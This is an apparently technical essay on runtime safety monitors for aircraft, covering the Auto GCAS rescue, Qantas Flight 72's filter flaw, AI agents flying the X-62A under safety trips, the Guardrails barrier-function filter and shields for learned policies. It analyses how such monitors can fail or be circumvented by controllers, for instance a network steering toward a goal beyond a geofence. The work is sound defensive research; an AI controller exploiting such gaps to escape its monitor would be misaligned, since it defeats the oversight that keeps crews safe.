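In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over the Arizona desert fainted in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft went into a dive. Hobbs and colleagues recount that it fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A voice in the cockpit called "altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. The student's instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, watched from another aircraft and radioed the student to recover, with growing urgency, as the F-16 passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet.

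At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Shapiro gives the altitude as under 4,400 feet, which is consistent if measured from sea level, because the desert floor is well above sea level. O'Sullivan could not tell at first whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft. The recording from the student's head-up display, which projects flight data in front of the pilot, showed that the system had.

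The student could not respond to the warnings or radio calls, so a system that only warns, as DJI's geofence now does in the United States, would have failed here.

Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder. O'Sullivan thought he could not have recovered without help in the time left. The speed of the descent supports that view, though the student's response leaves some doubt.

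### Lives saved and crashes forecast

Lockheed Martin's count of 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved by Auto GCAS is the highest published figure. The company's page is undated, but the count must be later than AFRL's total of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, which included a rescue in July 2020.

Auto GCAS might have entered service much earlier. Shapiro reports that it worked in the early 1990s, but that the Air Force stopped the programme because of a study of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the study and found that it listed accidents without the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. With the hours included, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

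Later forecasts also started from historical accident rates. The Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the remaining life of its F-16 fleet. The system has already saved more pilots than that. For the F-35, a newer fighter that received the system in 2019, the programme office estimates that it will prevent more than 26 ground collisions. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions but does not explain how that figure was reached.

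Calculating a success rate requires the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground despite the system, as well as the number of rescues. Flight testing provides better evidence about the recovery manoeuvre. By autumn 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If the tests were representative and independent, the failure rate is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. But the testers could only cover situations they had thought of. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2016 that the test squadron was still trying out fixes for problems found in the field.

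### Flight 72

On an A330, the pilots' sidesticks send commands to computers, which move the elevators. These are the surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. The computers also monitor the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Two automatic functions guard against this, and both can override the pilot. High angle-of-attack protection lowers the nose before a stall, and anti pitch-up compensation counters a tendency of the nose to rise at high speed.

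On 7 October 2008, Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed what followed in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). The aircraft had three air data units, which measure quantities such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. At 12:40:26 local time, one of them began to send brief false values, or spikes. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected. The crew received some warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and others that it was flying too fast. The captain distrusted his fluctuating display and flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display.

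At 12:42:27, the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It descended 690 feet before he could return it to its cruising altitude. At 12:45:08, the nose dropped again, less steeply, and the aircraft lost 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed at 13:32.

The first drop threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. More than 60 passengers had been seated with their seat belts unfastened. The drop injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 needed hospital treatment. Turbulence did not contribute to the drop, and the aircraft had not been close to a stall.

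### How the spikes passed the filter

The unit's processor had apparently been labeling the value of one quantity as another. The unit's self-tests marked its inertial data, such as pitch, as invalid, but its air data as valid. The ATSB could not find the original cause. It judged software bugs and electromagnetic interference unlikely, but could not rule out a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip.

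Airbus had designed the flight computers to tolerate one faulty unit. For most quantities they used the median of the three readings, which a single wrong reading can hardly shift. For angle of attack they used the average of sensors 1 and 2 instead, because of aerodynamic effects at the places where the sensors sit. To keep a bad reading out of that average, they followed three rules:

1. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median of all three, the computers ignored the current readings for 1.2 seconds and used the last good value.
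2. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next average of sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it with the median or limiting how far it could jump.

These rules stopped a single spike, a permanent error and a gradual drift. They failed if one short spike started the 1.2-second period and another was present when it ended. Airbus simulated this sequence and found that it reproduced the elevator movement in the flight recorder's data:

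| Stage | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| During the 1.2 seconds | false spike of under 1 s | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| End of the 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, second spike | 2.3° | about 26° |
| After the second spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | falls gradually from 26° |

An erroneous angle-of-attack value of 26° activated both protective functions. High angle-of-attack protection contributed 4° of elevator movement and the other function 6°, giving the recorded total of 10°. The captain's sidestick had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds, until the value had fallen far enough. A value above 30° would have done less harm, because the computers would have switched to a mode without high angle-of-attack protection, leaving at most 6° of elevator movement.

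The spare computers did not prevent a recurrence. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that checks them. The two channels sampled the spikes at slightly different moments and calculated different elevator positions, which made the first computer give up control. But its replacement used the same algorithm and received data from the same faulty unit, so a similar pattern of spikes produced the second drop. Sha and colleagues had pointed out this weakness in identical copies of software, and here it affected a protection system.

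### A flaw introduced by a repair

Airbus added the 1.2-second memory to fix an earlier problem. It had first used the algorithm from its smaller A320, which had no such memory. During a test flight of an A340 in December 1991, two sensors on one side of the aircraft were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the other side. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm, choosing 1.2 seconds because it considered this the longest an aircraft could safely manoeuvre on an old value. After that, the computers had to obtain a new value, which made it possible for the second spike to get through.

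Airbus had considered the danger of a false activation in its safety assessment, which described a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew". The assessment classified this as hazardous and set a target of less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours, stricter than the rules required. But it identified only one possible cause, similar wrong readings from two air data units at once. The units' manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes among the possible faults, and neither company had seen them before. Simulations and flight tests therefore did not include two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

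Statistics from ordinary service would not have revealed the flaw either. The same unit had sent spikes for half an hour on a flight in September 2006 without affecting the aircraft's path, and on Flight 72 the computers filtered out nearly all of the spikes. By the end of 2009, the A330 and the related A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with only this one accident of its kind. That is about 3.6 per 100 million flight hours, which the ATSB found to be within the permitted range for a hazardous event. But a rate based on one event is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval extends to about 20 per 100 million hours, twice the permitted maximum.

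### Limiting the harm and removing the flaw

The ATSB considered it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed the aircraft. The 10° command was close to the maximum the two functions could produce together. Anti pitch-up compensation worked only at high speed, with the landing gear and flaps retracted. Below 500 feet, high angle-of-attack protection acted only after the reading had stayed too high for two seconds, by which time the computers would have rejected a faulty unit. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet after a false activation, even if the crew did nothing.

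The crew of Flight 72 received no message identifying the faulty air data and had no procedure for switching off the unit that produced it. As a first step, Airbus gave crews such a procedure. Within months, on 27 December 2008, a different unit on another Qantas A330 developed the same fault, and the crew used the procedure to switch off its air data after 28 seconds.

Airbus then removed the 1.2-second memory. The new algorithm still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it checks all three for consistency and oscillation, and rejects a faulty unit for the rest of the flight. Qantas had installed the new software on all its A330s by November 2009. According to ATSB (2011), incorrect data from any one unit can no longer affect the algorithm. Airbus also reviewed how the computers handled other measurements and found further, less serious weaknesses.

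### Assurance for false activations

Both systems can take control from a competent pilot, so a mistaken activation can itself cause an accident. Engineers therefore need evidence both that the monitor acts in time and that it stays inactive when it should. They could not have found the A330's flaw by testing only whether the aircraft lowered its nose before a real stall.

The evidence has to cover the data the monitor receives. The ATSB recommends checking safety-critical functions against different input values in each mode of operation, especially during transitions between modes. The A330's flaw was in such a transition, when the algorithm switched from the remembered value back to live readings. Checking a whole flight-control system this way is impractical, but the ATSB thinks it is justifiable for a small change or a critical function. The property to verify could be "no sequence of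 readings from a single faulty unit can trigger a nose-down command". The ATSB doubts that such a general requirement would have helped by itself, because Airbus already assumed that its algorithm met it. Anyone trying to prove the property would have had to consider a second spike, which a list of known faults could leave out.

Stricter filtering also creates a risk, because a computer that dismisses every sudden rise in angle of attack will dismiss some real ones and leave the aircraft unprotected when it is about to stall. Waiting two seconds for confirmation works for the A330 near the ground, but in the dive calculated above, an F-16 would lose more than 430 metres of altitude in an extra two seconds. A pilot override can also remove protection when it is needed. It would not have prevented the Arizona rescue, because the pilot was unconscious and could not have used it. But if the A330's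 captain could cancel stall protection by pulling back on the stick, the protection would fail when pulling back was causing the stall.

### From human pilots to learned policies

A runtime monitor's service record depends on the primary controller, even though its mathematical guarantee does not. Fighter pilots usually avoid the ground themselves, so they seldom need Auto GCAS. If its recovery failed once in 1,000 activations, there would still be about a 99% chance of seeing no failures in 13 activations. At that rate, a learned policy that triggered the system ten times an hour would crash about once every 100 hours. It might also reach speeds and attitudes that neither pilots nor testers had tried. The 1,670 test recoveries are better evidence for use with a learned policy than the rescues are, because they test the manoeuvre regardless of who started the dive, but they apply only to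 dives similar to those in the tests.

Auto GCAS also relies on the pilot to fly safely once it hands back control. The student in Arizona had regained consciousness and did not want to continue the dive, but a neural network with a faulty input could command the same dive again as soon as it got control back.

On Flight 72, human judgement limited the damage when the protection was at fault. The captain stopped relying on the display fed by the bad unit and corrected both drops promptly, but he didn't pull too hard because that would have thrown people about more violently. A learned policy that took its angle of attack from the same unit might also have reacted to the spikes and compounded the computers' error.

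## Flight limits enforced on the X-62A test aircraft

Learned policies, programs trained to fly, have controlled the X-62A VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulation Test Aircraft) with people on board. The aircraft is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 fighter jet whose software can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California has used it for more than two decades to evaluate flight-control designs, and AI agents have also flown it since late 2022.

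The Air Force has published few figures on how the aircraft's limits performed during the AI flights. A separate experiment called Guardrails produced detailed data on enforced limits on the same aircraft, but with a human pilot flying.

### Safety trips and safety pilots

The oldest layer of protection is a set of "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for AI in 2022. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the experience "disconcerting" because the situation seems to get worse before it slowly improves. He still rated every AI flight test as "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in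 an F-16.

The trips form a Simplex architecture with a person as the final backup. They confine experiments to a smaller range of speeds, attitudes and loads than an F-16 can handle, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. The safety pilot can also disconnect the experimental controller at any time. Calspan, a company that helps operate the aircraft, describes its unmodified safety systems as the ultimate protection in AI tests.

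Trips of this kind check the aircraft's own condition, such as its angle of attack, airspeed, roll rate and load factor (lift divided by weight, which the pilot feels as g-force). They do not check for other aircraft or airspace boundaries, which need additional software or the pilot's attention.

### The Have Leash hazard analysis

Before AI agents flew on the X-62A, a team led by the Air Force Research Laboratory worked out what such software would have to prevent. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) imagined a flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would steer the X-62A or a Learjet into formation behind a crewed lead aircraft. A safety filter would prevent collisions and enforce a geofence, the trips would enforce the flight limits, and a safety pilot would monitor both. The filter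 had to keep the aircraft within the flight limits because a trip would disconnect both the filter and the network.

Layers like these protect each other only if they don't fail together, so the team listed events that could cause several hazards at once. Losing GPS, for example, could lead the aircraft both to come too close to another and to leave its permitted airspace. The filter would be little help because it calculates both distances from position data. The team also listed excessively violent manoeuvres as a hazard, citing Auto GCAS's rule that a recovery must do no harm, and noted that g-forces could make a pilot lose consciousness. A network that turned too hard could therefore disable the pilot who was supposed to take over from it.

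Some rules did not suit a hard boundary. Crossing the lead aircraft's jet wash quickly may be harmless, but staying in it wears out the aircraft and can cause a loss of control. The team therefore set a "soft" constraint that the wingman should stay 50 feet away from the path the lead had flown in the past 60 seconds. The network would learn soft constraints in training, and the safety pilot would watch for violations.

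### The dogfights of 2022 and 2023

The AI flights were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency. The first agents to fly came from four developers: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (DARPA, 2023). The agents had learned to fight by trial and error in billions of simulated engagements. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, those simulations at first had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The developers added one before live flights began.

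In September 2023, the X-62A fought mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from meeting, and a safety pilot would have had almost no time to react to a bad command.

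Kohler writes that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots had not needed to take control in the earlier flights either. Hefron said the results of the dogfights were classified and did not release them.

These statements concern the pilots' interventions. Neither account reports how often an automatic trip disconnected an agent, or how close the agents came to the limits. Without the count, it is unclear whether the agents triggered the trips often enough to test them thoroughly or stayed well inside the limits and never triggered them. The flights show that the arrangement as a whole worked, but they provide little evidence about the limits themselves.

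### HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS

Later tests involved harder tasks for the agents. In a programme called Have Remy, described by The Aviationist (2026), students at the school helped develop agents that evaded missiles at the edge of the X-62A's flight envelope. The students also gave feedback on algorithms that compare an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation.

Two more programmes flew in April 2026, and the Air Force announced them on 4 August. In HAVE HEAT, an agent steered the X-62A towards a real T-38 jet using live data from an infrared sensor. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights and notes that earlier tests relied heavily on simulated sensor data. Integration and ground testing took three months, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled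 Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

The HAVE HOLIDAYS team installed an outside developer's agent on the X-62A and tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the Air Force's own account, uses that phrase but does not explain how the rules work, how often they intervened or whether the aircraft ever crossed a limit. The published number of intercepts measures how well the agent did its job, and there is no corresponding figure for the safety rules.

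DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an aircraft other than the X-62A, an F-16 converted from the operational fleet, with a human supervising.

### Control barrier functions

The Guardrails experiment is far better documented. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, publish both the mathematics and the flight recordings. Their filter builds on control barrier functions. Such a function, h, is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and in every state of the set some available command u must satisfy

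ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A simple choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. The fastest rate at which h can shrink is then proportional to h, so h cannot decrease when it reaches 0, as forward invariance requires.

If h is an aircraft's distance from a straight fence and γ is 0.1 per second, the aircraft may approach the fence at up to 200 m/s when it is 2,000 metres away, but at no more than 50 m/s when it is 500 metres away. A jet flying at 200 m/s cannot slow down that much, so it has to turn until its path is within about 14° of parallel to the fence.

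This example also shows why plain distance is a poor barrier function for an aircraft. The pilot's command changes the roll rate, which changes the bank angle, which changes the heading, which finally changes the approach speed. No command can therefore lower the approach speed at the moment the condition requires it. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, construct functions that also account for heading and bank angle. But they assume in their proof that the aircraft can carry out commands of any size, and they kept the commands reasonable by tuning the filter in simulation.

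### Computing the safe set from a backup turn

Guardrails avoids this problem by simulating a manoeuvre that respects the aircraft's limits. Let φ_b(θ, x) be the state that the aircraft would reach after θ seconds if the backup controller took over in state x. The filter simulates the next T seconds and computes

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min h(φ_b(θ, x)) for 0 ≤ θ ≤ T }

The first term is non-negative if the manoeuvre ends in a state the backup can maintain, and the second is the smallest margin to any limit during the manoeuvre. The safe set is where h_I ≥ 0. If there are several limits, h is the smallest of their margins.

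The backup on the X-62A was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. At speed V and bank angle σ, such a turn has a load factor n and a radius R of

n = 1/cos σ, R = V²/(g tan σ)

At 200 m/s and a bank of 60°, the aircraft pulls 2 g and turns with a radius of about 2,350 metres. If it starts 5,000 metres from the fence and heading straight for it, it comes closest after turning through 90°. Ignoring the time it takes to roll, it is then still 2,650 metres away, so h_I is 2,650 metres. h_I reaches zero when the aircraft is 2,350 metres from the fence, because a turn started there would just touch it. A bank of 75° shortens the radius to about 1,090 metres but raises the load to 3.9 g.

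The turn is a valid backup for a single straight fence because the aircraft ends up flying away from it. In a closed area, the aircraft would eventually reach the opposite side, so the backup would have to continue into a circle.

### Blending the pilot's command with the backup

Where a Simplex monitor would switch to the turn at h_I = 0, Guardrails gradually mixes the pilot's command k_d with the backup command k_b:

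k = (1 − λ)k_d + λk_b

λ = exp(−β max(0, h_I))

The constant β determines how close to the limit the mixing becomes noticeable. In the example below, β is 0.01 per metre, and the aircraft is flying wings-level above an altitude floor. The pilot pushes the nose down with a command of 0.5 g, while the backup commands 2 g to stop the descent.

| Margin h_I | λ | Blended command |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 0.007 | 0.51 g |
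| 100 m | 0.37 | 1.05 g |
| 10 m | 0.90 | 1.86 g |
| 0 m | 1 | 2 g |

At 500 metres, the pilot would not notice the filter. At 100 metres, the two commands nearly cancel out, leaving about 1 g, as in level flight. Closer to the floor, the aircraft pulls up whatever the pilot does.

The safety proof doesn't depend on the pilot's command. The aircraft's state changes continuously, so it can't leave the safe set without first passing through h_I = 0. At that point λ is 1, so the aircraft receives only the backup command, and the backup controller keeps it in the set.

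Blending also takes little computation. A filter that searches for the closest safe command must calculate how a small change in the present state would alter the whole simulated manoeuvre. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* that this requires solving n + n² differential equations for a model with n state variables. The Guardrails model has eight state variables, so such a filter would solve 72 equations in every cycle, while blending solves only the eight that describe the manoeuvre itself.

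This efficiency made the method practical for a small drone first. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) ran the filter on a 10-gram microcontroller on a racing drone. A human pilot flew the drone at a geofence at more than 100 km/h, and the filter stopped it in time. The backup was to brake and hover, with a push back inwards if the drone was close to the fence. The team had tested an earlier version of the algorithm only in simulation, because it tended to get stuck near the boundary when its model was inaccurate.

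### Fourteen tests in September 2024

Singletary's team and the Test Pilot School flew Guardrails on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. They completed 14 test points in five flights. The team believes this was the first use of a method based on control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

In the simplest test, the load factor had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot tried to exceed that range by pulling hard on the stick. Guardrails cut off any command outside the range, without needing a backup turn.

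For the altitude test, the team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet and tried to push through the ceiling, then through the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control, and λ dropped quickly when the pilot steered away from a limit.

The geofence test required Guardrails to coordinate roll and load factor. The pilot flew straight at the fence, and after about 25 seconds the filter began to bank the aircraft until it flew parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried to roll towards the forbidden side for about another 25 seconds, but λ was close to 1 and the aircraft held its course.

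The remaining tests combined limits. In one, the pilot approached the fence with the nose about 5° down to reach the fence and the floor at nearly the same time. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60° and pulled up with 1 to 3 g. In another, it held the aircraft parallel to the fence by banking to 75°, which is almost the steepest level turn that the 4-g limit allows. The pilot then flew away, turned back for a second attempt and pulled up hard at the floor. Guardrails allowed the pull-up but limited the command to 4 g. The longest test lasted ten minutes and included repeated attempts to break every limit.

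### Overshoots, oscillation and missing wind

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate on the 14 test points, but their own recordings show that the load factor briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The cause was the model. It treats the load factor N as a quantity that follows the command u with a simple lag:

Ṅ = (u − N)/τ

where τ is a time constant. If u never exceeds 4 g, then N cannot rise any further once it has reached 4 g, so the model proves that the limit holds. The real aircraft's control surfaces and airframe respond in a more complicated way, and the load factor overshot the command. The violations were small, and the team suggests two remedies: cutting off commands somewhat below the true limit, or using a better model of the actuators. Still, this was a proved limit that the aircraft exceeded in flight, even though the software worked exactly as designed.

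The model also simplifies by treating the aircraft as a point with no angle of attack or sideslip and by leaving out wind. In the 60-degree turn calculated above, the aircraft needs about 18 seconds to become parallel to the fence. A wind of 30 m/s towards the fence would carry it more than 500 metres farther in that time. Guardrails corrects for part of such an error because it recalculates the turn continually and starts blending before the margin is gone, but the theorem doesn't cover wind. Adding a margin for the strongest expected wind would restore the guarantee but reduce the usable airspace, as it did for Safeguard's buffer.

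When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. Closer to the floor, λ rose, giving the backup more control, and the backup pushed the aircraft away. The pilot then regained a larger share of control and brought it back. A function λ that took control from the pilot more decisively would have damped this motion, but the team decided against it so that the pilot would keep adequate control near the limit. They also found that Guardrails began to intervene relatively far from the floor, which amounts to a false block for a pilot who wants to use that airspace.

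Experiments have given conflicting results on whether blending is especially prone to oscillation. In the 2022 drone paper, a simulated pendulum oscillated under an optimising filter with aggressive settings but moved smoothly under blending. Van Wijk and colleagues found the reverse in a simulated vehicle whose primary controller always accelerated towards the boundary while the backup always braked. They propose replacing the fixed exponential curve for λ with a calculation of the smallest λ that still satisfies the barrier condition, which removed the oscillation in simulation. The choice of settings evidently matters at least as much as the type of filter.

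### A human in place of a neural network

A human pilot, not a neural network, was the primary controller in all the Guardrails flights, but the paper presents Guardrails as a supervisor for both AI and human pilots. The paper's lead author, Andrew Singletary, has a commercial interest in that broader claim because he is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, which turns this research into safety products for robots.

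The mathematics supports the claim because the theorem requires the primary controller's commands to respect the input limits and not to jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly, and ordinary neural networks can meet both requirements. A pilot told to break the flight limits also tests the filter harder than a network that rarely approaches them. Have Leash followed similar reasoning in planning separate tests of the filter with a scripted controller in place of the network.

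But the theorem applies to the model, and how well the model fits the aircraft depends partly on the primary controller. The load factor overshot when a pilot pulled hard on the stick. A network could alternate between extreme commands many times a second, which might excite responses that a simple lag leaves out. It may also continue indefinitely, whereas a pilot would notice the aircraft starting to bounce and could stop pushing. Under blending, part of each command still reaches the aircraft until λ is 1, while a Simplex switch would cut the network off completely.

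A network might also fly the aircraft into states that the tests did not cover. The backup turn assumes less than 90° of bank, but a dogfighting agent may well fly upside down. The model also takes the airspeed as given, although the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some of the tests. The team suggests limiting pitch and angle of attack to prevent such losses of speed. The X-62A's safety trips also protect against such states, but a production aircraft with Guardrails alone would not have them.

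There were also only 14 test points. Even if they had been a random sample of everything a primary controller might do, and ignoring the overshoots, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence. The case for Guardrails therefore rests mostly on the proof and on how closely the model matches the aircraft.

The closest published test with a network took place in simulation. Molnar and colleagues had a network trained by reinforcement learning fly a detailed model of the X-62A on a course towards another aircraft. Their filter, designed with a much simpler model, steered it clear. The network's task was only to hold altitude, heading and speed, which gave it no incentive to counter the filter, and the team left flight tests to future work. A more informative flight test would give a network a goal on the far side of the fence, start the aircraft from steep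 and inverted attitudes in a strong wind, and report every overshoot and safety trip.

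## Monitors around neural network controllers in simulation

In the Guardrails flights, the primary controller was always a human pilot. In simulation, researchers can put a learned policy in that role, run it thousands of times, switch the monitor off and count the violations. Such experiments test the claim that a monitor keeps a system safe whatever the primary controller does. They also measure how often the policy completes its task and how often the monitor has to act, neither of which the guarantee covers.

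### A checked plan in reserve

The Simplex architecture normally needs a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance, which is difficult for complicated machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under software control.) Their backup can itself be an unverified neural network, because the monitor checks every plan it produces. Each control cycle has five steps:

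1. The primary controller reads the state and proposes one command, z.
2. The backup controller proposes a whole sequence of commands that begins with z and then tries to bring the system to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence and accepts it only if it is permanently safe. This means that the system stays in the constraint set during the sequence, and also afterwards if it repeats the last command for ever.
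4. An accepted sequence replaces the one held in reserve. If the monitor rejects the sequence or runs out of time, the old one stays.
5. The system carries out the first command of the sequence in reserve and deletes it from the list.

For a robot driving towards a wall, the sequence might be to accelerate for one step and then brake to a stop. If the simulated robot hits the wall, the monitor rejects the sequence, and the real robot carries out the rest of the previous sequence, which is to brake.

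The safety theorem guarantees that the system never leaves the constraint set, whatever the two controllers propose, if a permanently safe sequence is in reserve at the start and the monitor accepts only permanently safe sequences. The proof is by induction. In every cycle, the sequence in reserve is either a new one that has just passed the check or the remainder of one that passed earlier, and both are permanently safe from the current state.

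The second condition is hard to meet. The monitor needs an accurate model of the machine. If there are disturbances such as wind, it also needs their limits and must check every disturbance within them. Finally, it needs a way to establish safety for all time from a finite simulation.

The team points out that a monitor that rejected every sequence would also satisfy the theorem, so they prove a second theorem about when the primary controller keeps control throughout. Each of the primary controller's commands must lead to a state from which a permanently safe sequence exists, the backup must always find such a sequence, and the monitor must accept every permanently safe sequence. Real controllers rarely meet these conditions in full, so experiments are needed to determine how much control the primary keeps.

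### Aircraft and robots on collision courses

The team's main test placed simulated F-16s evenly around a circle up to 90,000 feet across, all flying towards the centre. The primary controller was a simple autopilot that steered each aircraft to the opposite side. The backup used neural networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Other researchers had made the networks by compressing the system's original lookup table, which took up hundreds of gigabytes. ACAS Xu was designed around encounters between two aircraft, so the team ran a copy for every pair.

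The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision. It accepted a plan only if all the aircraft ended up nearly level and had been moving apart for several seconds, because two aircraft that are already moving apart will continue to do so if they fly straight at constant speed. The initial backup plan was for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles forever.

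| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the neural networks were safe on their own but sent the aircraft on long detours. Under Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft flew much closer to their direct routes. With 15 aircraft, they settled into a pattern resembling a roundabout that nobody had programmed.

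The last result left a margin of only six inches, which is enough in a simulation where the monitor's model matches the simulated aircraft exactly. Real aircraft would need a larger margin to allow for wind and model error. Computing time is another obstacle. The team's laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it had to simulate 15 in turn, it would cover only about seven seconds of flight in each two-second control interval, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. When a check doesn't finish in time, the aircraft safely follow the plan in reserve, but the autopilot loses control even if its command was safe.

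A second test used small robots that also had to cross a circle. Both controllers planned by numerical optimisation, and the team made them unreliable by stopping the optimisation early. In a run with 12 robots, the monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the required minimum was 1.7. For a run with seven robots, the team also checked every position that sensor errors or small disturbances could produce, which took about two milliseconds.

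### Shields

Black-Box Simplex checks one plan at a time, whereas a shield uses a table that lists the permitted actions for every state. Könighofer and colleagues describe how a program computes this table from a rule and a model of the environment. The rule is usually a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. It can be as simple as "two robots never collide", or it can include a deadline, such as "whenever the first signal rises, the second rises within five steps". For a rule with a deadline, the state must include a countdown as well as the robot's position.

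The computation treats the problem as a game in which the robot chooses an action and the environment chooses the worst result the model allows. An action is permitted if, whatever its result, the robot can still obey the rule forever.

In this example, a robot on a grid of six cells must move at every step. Cell F is forbidden, so the rule is "always not F", written G ¬F in temporal logic.

| | | |
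|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| D | E | F (forbidden) |

The floor of the top row is slippery, so a robot that tries to move left or right there may end up in the cell below its starting point. Moves up and down always work.

The program starts with W₀, the set of all cells except F, and repeatedly removes cells that the robot cannot leave safely:

Wₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wₖ : some move from s has all its possible results in Wₖ}

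The first pass removes C because the robot's only moves from there are down, which leads into F, and left, which may also take it down into F. The second pass removes nothing because every remaining cell still has a safe move, so the safe set is A, B, D and E.

| Cell | Moves and possible results | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | right (B or D), down (D) | right, down |
| B | left (A or E), right (C or E), down (E) | left, down |
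| D | up (A), right (E) | up, right |
| E | left (D), up (B), right (F) | left, up |

The shield blocks the move right from B because it can lead to C, which is a trap. A monitor that checked only one step ahead would allow the move, since neither of its possible results is forbidden.

A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from, and a post-shield replaces an unsafe action after the policy chooses it. Both guarantee safety only if the model of the environment includes everything that can happen. For example, if the bottom row were slippery too and a robot moving left from E could slide the wrong way into F, the table would permit a fatal move.

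Often no action is perfectly safe. A probabilistic shield calculates the chance of obeying the rule after each action, assuming the safest behaviour from then on, and blocks any action whose chance is below a threshold. Suppose the robot slips 10% of the time. Moving left from C is safe with probability 0.9. Moving right from B leads to C nine times out of ten and otherwise to E, so it is safe with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91. A shield with a threshold of 0.9 would allow this move. But the threshold limits only the risk of each action, and the risk of the whole run can be much higher. A policy that kept returning to B and moving right would have only a 39% chance (0.91¹⁰) of obeying the rule through ten attempts.

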